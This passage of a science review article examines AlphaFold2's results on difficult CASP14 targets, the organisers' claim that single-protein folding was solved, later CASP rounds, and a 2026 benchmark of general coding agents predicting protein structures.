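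The team also trained the network on longer stretches of protein during the round, which fixed the collapse. When the team later reran all the targets with this final version, the manual changes added only 0.01 points.

### Scores on the hard targets

Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Evaluation of Models for Difficult Targets in the 14th Round*, assessed 23 FM and 15 FM/TBM units. AlphaFold2's first models averaged 84.6 GDT_TS, with 33 of the 38 scoring above 70, 29 above 80 and 14 above 90. The best first models from all other groups, chosen separately for each target, averaged 66.5, and no single one of those groups did as well. AlphaFold2's average z-score was 2.51, and the next group, David Baker's, averaged 1.02.

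AlphaFold2 also placed side chains well. On seven hard targets with high-resolution experimental structures, it averaged 62.6 on a 100-point side-chain score, compared with 29.8 for the next best groups.

Published summaries of CASP14 often give higher numbers because they include easier targets. AlphaFold2's median was 92.4 over all categories, but Bouatta and colleagues give 87 for FM targets alone. The share of models above 90, the usual practical ceiling, varies in the same way:

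| Units | Models counted | Share above 90 GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| All 96 | Best from any group | About two-thirds |
| 92 domains in DeepMind's count | AlphaFold2's best of five | 58, or 63% |
| 38 FM and FM/TBM | AlphaFold2's first | 14, or 37% |
| 23 FM | Best from any group | About 30% |

Experimental error may partly explain the lower share for FM units. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that most FM structures came from lower-resolution X-ray data, electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), while 90 per cent of the easiest targets had good X-ray data. The organisers could not separate the effect of experimental error from that of missing templates.

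AlphaFold2's accuracy did not depend on the size of the protein. In CASP13, models of hard targets had come close to atomic accuracy only when the target had at most 154 residues. AlphaFold2 scored above 70 on 14 of the 15 hard units longer than 150 residues, and above 80 on 12 of them. Its model of the whole of T1053, which has two domains and 576 residues, scored 89.4.

AlphaFold2's lead was largest on the hardest targets. On T1065s2, an FM/TBM unit, it scored 98.5 and Baker's group scored 96.2. On T1049, an FM unit, it scored 93.1 and the next best model scored 71.3. Lupas and colleagues reported that on the hardest targets AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 and the second-best models below 60.

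Part of this pattern follows from how CASP sorts its targets. *Target Classification in the 14th Round of the Critical Assessment* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) describes using the average score of the top 20 servers as one measure of difficulty, so a target counts as hard partly because AlphaFold2's rivals did badly on it. Scores near 100 also leave little room for a lead on easy targets. Neither point explains why the scores of the best models, nearly all of them AlphaFold2's, fell only from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest.

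### What 87 and 43 look like

T1064 is ORF8, a small protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. It evolves quickly, and DeepMind's first search found only 19 aligned sequences. AlphaFold2's first model scored 87.0, while the next best group's scored 42.9.

The model that scored 87.0 fits the crystal structure with an RMSD of 1.4 ångströms over 96.7 per cent of its residues. The few residues that are more than 1 ångström off are at one end of the chain, in two neighbouring loops and at the edge of a flexible loop that the assessors had excluded. That end of the chain and the two neighbouring loops lie where two copies of the protein meet in the crystal. Kinch and colleagues therefore thought the model was close to the best possible for a prediction of a single molecule.

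In the model that scored 42.9, most of the strands are arranged roughly correctly, but the first is out of place. It lies near its correct partner, the last strand, but not where the two would join into a sheet. Even over the best-fitting 81.5 per cent of the protein, the RMSD is 3.1 ångströms. A biologist could have guessed the family of folds from this model but could not have relied on it for the position of a particular side chain.

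ORF8 was one of the targets with manual help, and its result also depended on how AlphaFold2 ranked its models. The five models averaged only about 75, nearly 12 points below the one ranked first. The team used AlphaFold2's confidence estimate to choose among many runs, and this estimate closely tracked the true accuracy.

### The misses

AlphaFold2's first models scored below 70 on five of the 38 units. Two of these, T1027 and T1029, had experimental structures from NMR. NMR detects which hydrogen atoms are close together in the dissolved protein, and researchers then calculate structures that fit those distances.

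On T1029, AlphaFold2's best model scored only 47 GDT_TS, and its first model came third. The low score was probably due mainly to an error in the experimental structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, reanalysed the NMR measurements, using the AlphaFold2 model as a guide. The revised structure agreed with the model at 89 GDT_TS, though some of that agreement is circular because the model had guided the revision. But the original model already fitted the NMR data better than the original experimental structure did. Tejero, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, report that the revised structure also did better on other checks, including measurements of bond orientation.

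T1027 is *Gaussia* luciferase, a light-producing enzyme, and much of it moves. AlphaFold2's best model scored 67 and fitted the NMR data less well than the experimental structure did. In *Hidden Structural States of Proteins Revealed by Conformer Selection with AlphaFold-NMR*, Huang, Ramelot and colleagues (2025) later used a modified AlphaFold2 procedure to generate many alternative models and selected those that fitted the data. They found two states, one with a loop closed over a pocket that is probably the active site and one with the loop open. Together, these states explained 218 NMR signals that the original structure did not. A single structure was therefore an incomplete standard for judging predictions of this protein.

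NMR targets as a class were not difficult for AlphaFold2, which scored 90 on the third one, T1055. Tejero and colleagues also tested it on six small, fairly rigid proteins and found that its models generally fitted the NMR data at least as well as the experimental structures did.

The other three misses were parts of larger assemblies. Dozens of copies of T1047s1 form a ring in the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that bacteria swim with, and a loop from each copy sits in the neighbouring copy. AlphaFold2 predicted a long sheet in T1047s1 but set it at the wrong angle and curled it incorrectly, for a score of 50.5. When the assessors compared the model with a version of the structure that had the loop in its own copy, the score rose to 59.7, so the swapped loop explains less than a quarter of the shortfall from 90.

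T1047s2-D3 comes from a partner protein in the same ring. T1070-D1 is part of a virus tail fibre, and more than half of it forms regular strands only when three copies wind around each other. CASP had not told the groups how the flagellar ring fitted together, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that in that sense the error on T1047s1 was not a failure of computation. The predicted shape was still wrong for the protein as it exists in the cell.

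### Hidden templates and new folds

A sceptic could object that AlphaFold2 did well because many FM targets were not truly new. Kinch and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the targets in the topology category had distant relatives of known structure, 26 per cent had folds similar to known ones without evidence of common ancestry, and 26 per cent had new folds. These shares match 11, 6 and 6 of the 23 FM units. ORF8 belongs to the first group because its fold resembles part of a human immune receptor already in the archive.

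The assessors could use the solved structures to find these relatives, while predictors had only the sequences. Many of the relatives would also have been poor templates. T1096-D1 is distantly related to a known bacterial protein, but the closest template scored only 20.8 on LGA_S, a 100-point scale of structural similarity that ignores sequence. The best templates for the 38 units rarely scored above 50.

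For all 38 units, AlphaFold2's model was closer to the true structure than the best template was, and its similarity scores were on average more than 145 per cent higher. For T1037, a polymerase segment of 404 residues, the best template scored 15.3 and AlphaFold2's model scored 92.7. The best models from other groups scored higher than the best template on 35 of the 38 units, with an average improvement of about 95 per cent. Copying a hidden template could not have produced these results, although distant relatives in the training data may still have helped.

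The new folds are a stricter test. Four of them were segments of the viral polymerase, and DeepMind's models of these scored 94.9 (T1035), 87.3 (T1037), 83.8 (T1042) and 71.7 (T1040). Their average, 84.4, is almost the same as AlphaFold2's average over all 38 hard units. *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment*, the conference slides of Kinch, Pei and colleagues, also lists T1047s2-D3 as a new fold, and it was among AlphaFold2's five misses.

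A fold counts as new if its overall arrangement is new, even though parts of it may appear in known proteins. T1035 consists of five helices in an order that no known protein shared, but one archived protein contained a close match to helices two to four, and another contained a match to helices three to five. AlphaFold2 could have learned both pieces from existing structures, but it still had to predict how they fitted together.

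## The claim that the problem was solved, and the tests since 2020

In their overview of the 2020 round, the CASP organisers Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". By this they mean computing the structure of one protein from its amino-acid sequence. John Moult, a co-author, made the same claim for single chains in his closing remarks at the conference. Randolph's 2026 Scientific American article, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that Moult called the problem "largely solved".

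The assessors had at first wondered whether the results were genuine. At a meeting in August 2020, when they knew DeepMind only as group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, also on the assessment team, offered a test that ruled out cheating. For almost a decade they had held X-ray data on target T1100, a receptor from the membrane of a single-celled organism, but had been unable to work out its structure. X-ray detectors record the brightness of the diffracted beams but not their phases, and crystallographers need both to determine a structure. Molecular replacement supplies the missing phases by fitting a similar structure into the crystal, but that structure must be very close to the real one.

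AlphaFold2's models, which scored around 80 GDT_TS, readily solved the old data. Nobody had the structure before then, so it could not have been leaked. The next best groups' models scored around 55 and had good overall topology, but they had too many local errors to be of much use in solving the data.

Lupas and colleagues concluded that the basic problem was solved for most proteins, provided that the program had access to the sequence and structure databases and that the protein folded at all. AlphaFold2 also roughly met the standard AlQuraishi had set in 2018, an average GDT_TS of about 85. The press was enthusiastic too. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold2 the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date in its summary, though its headline qualified the praise.

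### Objections to the verdict

"The protein folding problem" can mean predicting the final structure or explaining how the chain folds into it. AlphaFold2 only predicts the structure, and critics objected that a solution should bring understanding. Lupas and colleagues dismissed this objection as semantics. That is a fair defence of the CASP verdict, because CASP has asked for structures, not explanations, since 1994. But they also listed what a sequence determines besides the final structure, including the folding path, the protein's movements and its binding partners. All of this was outside AlphaFold2's scope, and they called the program a first step towards it.

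In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining rough models because they assumed that only simulating the forces between atoms could achieve atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that this assumption was probably wrong, because no refined model in CASP14 came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy.

Another objection was that AlphaFold2 predicts a structure from an alignment of related sequences, whereas a real protein folds from its own sequence alone. Lupas and colleagues also called this semantics, but their reply is weaker here, because needing an alignment is a practical limit when a protein has no known relatives. The CASP14 results couldn't show how serious that limit was, since DeepMind had improved some of the shallowest alignments by hand.

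A third of targets fell short of experimental accuracy, which critics could also cite against the claim. The organisers' threshold for that accuracy was a GDT_TS of 90, which corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms, while a score of 80 corresponds to about 2.5. The best model scored at least 80 for three-quarters of the FM targets, so most of the shortfall was in the details of the structure rather than the overall fold.

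Some of those details may not have been errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite Daniel Rigden's analysis of seven targets whose best models differed from the experiment in small regions. Of the 105 residues in these regions, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their usual position. Using a larger sample from the next round, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) found in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* that errors were significantly larger at crystal contacts for all five methods they examined. However, only about 40 per cent of the badly placed regions were at a crystal contact or at an interface with another chain. Flexible loops may account for some of the rest.

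The organisers accepted the objection about complexes and moving proteins. Their claim covered single proteins, and they noted that most proteins work with others. Progress on complexes in CASP14 had been small.

### CASP15 and the end of the category

In 2022 the organisers merged free modelling and template-based modelling into one assessment of single proteins, because AlphaFold2 had done nearly as well on hard targets as on easy ones. Software still sorted the targets by the old criteria, and it labelled 39 of the 109 assessed units as free modelling, compared with 23 in CASP14.

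DeepMind did not enter, but other groups ran AlphaFold2 with standard settings as a baseline. The table gives the scores that Simpkin and colleagues reported for each method's first models. They count a GDT_TS of 45 as a correct topology.

| Method | Median GDT_TS | Units at 45 or above | Units at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings, ranked first | 89.7 | 94.4% | 49.5% |
| Yang | 89.3 | 97.2% | 47.2% |
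| UM-TBM | 87.4 | 96.3% | 42.2% |
| AlphaFold2, standard settings | 85.9 | 85.3% | 34.9% |
| ESM-single-sequence | 77.7 | 77.4% | 20.4% |

Most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold2. They searched more databases for related sequences, ran the program on several versions of the alignment and chose among the results. This raised the median score by only a few points but prevented most of the outright failures. The best method that did not use AlphaFold2, from David Baker's group, came 28th.

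DeepMind's AlphaFold2 entry had a median score of 92.4 in CASP14. Two years later, in CASP15, the standard AlphaFold2 program had a median score of 85.9. The network was largely the same, so most of the drop probably came from harder targets.

Units that fit the old FM label were also still harder to predict. Simpkin and colleagues identified 18 units on which most groups scored below 50. Seventeen of them were FM, which is 44 per cent of the FM units, and only one came from the 70 others. The remaining 22 FM units were much easier, so a missing template was not enough to make a target hard. The hardest targets also had very few related sequences. Seven of the 18 came from viruses, whose proteins evolve so fast that their relatives are difficult to recognise.

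Three of the hardest targets, T1122, T1130 and T1131, had no relatives in the main public databases. T1130 is an aphid protein of 159 residues. A few groups predicted it well, apparently because they found related sequences in the supplement to a published paper or in databases that the other groups had not searched.

CASP15 also tested protein language models, which learn from millions of sequences which amino acids tend to occur together and can then predict a structure from a single sequence, without an alignment. Simpkin and colleagues found that these models were nearly as good as the alignment methods for proteins with many related sequences, but fell further behind when there were fewer. Their developers had hoped they would help most with proteins that have few relatives. The best of the language models, ESM-single-sequence, ranked 74th of 118 groups.

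The cause of a failure can be hard to identify, as with T1122, an insect-virus protein whose best first model scored only 39. The protein had no known relatives, but its crystal is also unusually dense, and each molecule touches at least 16 others. The first 30 residues pack against these neighbours instead of against their own molecule, which a program given only one chain has little chance of predicting.

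### CASP16 and the plateau

The assessors of the 2024 round, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the best model for every evaluation unit had the right fold, including the 74 units in the main phase. They also found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and whether a template existed.

This result depends on the best model from any group, and for one unit, T1207-D1, very few groups got the fold right. The unit is a shortened piece of a protein from a bird virus. In the experimental structure, a segment near the end folds back and joins a sheet. Most models showed this segment as a long helix sticking out, which is probably its shape in the complete protein. The assessors suspect that cutting the protein changed its fold and that the programs, which are known to be insensitive to such cuts, did not predict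 the change. Björn Wallner's group, which generates very large numbers of models for each target, had the right fold in four of its five submissions. A biologist who ran a standard program once would probably have got the wrong fold.

T1207-D1 also illustrates the objection about understanding. A program that had learned how chains fold should detect when part of the chain is missing. However, Yuan and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 and its successor can accurately predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins without an alignment, which suggests that they have learned some physical rules.

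The other errors were mostly local:

- Two small units from an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA, T1228-D3 and T1228-D4, contain slightly bent helices. Most groups predicted longer, straight ones. The training data may be biased towards regular shapes.
- T1267s1-D1 is part of a bacterial defence complex. Most groups predicted its structured regions correctly but misplaced a loop that binds to a partner protein.
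- In T1226-D1, the only NMR target, many models had a helix where the experiment showed a flexible loop. The assessors think the helix could be a real alternative state, but nobody has tested this.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 as a public web server at the start of the 2024 round, and many groups used it. Even so, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compared the best model for each unit and found a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none from 2022 to 2024. They concluded that for most proteins the models already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows.

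The distribution of scores fits that explanation, since poor models became rarer while the top scores stayed the same. AlphaFold 3 and a public AlphaFold2 server had the same median score, but on seven targets AlphaFold2 scored more than ten points lower. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise saw barely any room for improvement in the backbone, though local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remained difficult to predict.

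The flat scores are much weaker evidence about proteins without relatives, because CASP16 included very few targets with shallow alignments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a minor effect of alignment depth and said they might have missed a drop at the shallow end. Target size appeared to matter most. Of the 21 units whose best model scored below 90, only three came from targets shorter than 500 residues. In CASP15, however, the five hardest targets were all fairly small. The choice of targets probably explains much of this difference. The score also penalises large proteins, since a small error in one place can shift everything beyond it.

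Predictions of complexes had improved greatly in CASP15, once groups applied AlphaFold's methods to them, but they were still far less reliable than predictions of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were particularly difficult to predict. An antibody and the molecule it recognises have not evolved together, so their sequences contain no paired mutations to show where they touch. Predictions of proteins that switch between several shapes were generally poor unless a template existed, though there were few targets.

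### CASP17

For the 2026 round, the organisers sought proteins that current methods handle badly. CASP (2026) describes the CASP16 results as suggesting "a performance plateau" and says the new round aims for breakthroughs in areas where deep learning has yet to succeed. Single proteins now belong to a category for difficult structures, which covers membrane proteins, very large proteins and proteins with weak evolutionary information, such as those with shallow alignments. The last group overlaps heavily with the FM targets that caused the most trouble in CASP15, but the organisers no longer define it by the absence of a template.

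The groups discussed the results in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a 30 November article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first for single proteins, both in the combined score and overall structural accuracy. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional related sequences, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The leading groups in the two previous rounds had used much the same approach.

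The information came from the supercomputing centre, and the article gives ranks but no scores, so it is not enough to show whether anyone has made progress on shallow alignments. For each of the three previous rounds, the assessors published their detailed papers in the year after the conference.

### General-purpose agents on the CASP16 targets

In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems not built for the task could predict protein structures. It gave CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are general language models that can write and run programs. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom and could not use specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold.

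The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 GDT_TS when it could search databases of sequences and structures. Without them it averaged 24.1, in the range of a random model. With database access, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close template, but where a search found no template, their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

The agents also had trouble choosing between their own attempts. When an agent had made two models of the same target, energy scores from Rosetta and from a traditional force field identified the better one barely more often than chance. Rosetta's users had faced a similar difficulty twenty years earlier.

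These targets were no longer blind. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* gives a public address for downloading the CASP16 structures, so a model might have seen some of them in training. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins but failed when he shuffled their sequences. He concluded that its training had included large numbers of protein sequences. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that general models rely on memory to fold proteins. The best agent scored 24.1, so it probably could not reproduce many of the CASP16 structures from memory, though it may have remembered a few.

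### The end of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, whose 2020 results had prompted the claim that the problem was solved. John Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2. Jumper had announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Other team members had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery company, many of them more than a year earlier. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server stayed online.

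Moult told Randolph that he was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it offered a clear test of success, and had passed that test. Randolph adds that "largely solved" applies to that benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Moult called these "a whole string" of problems that "certainly aren't fully solved yet".
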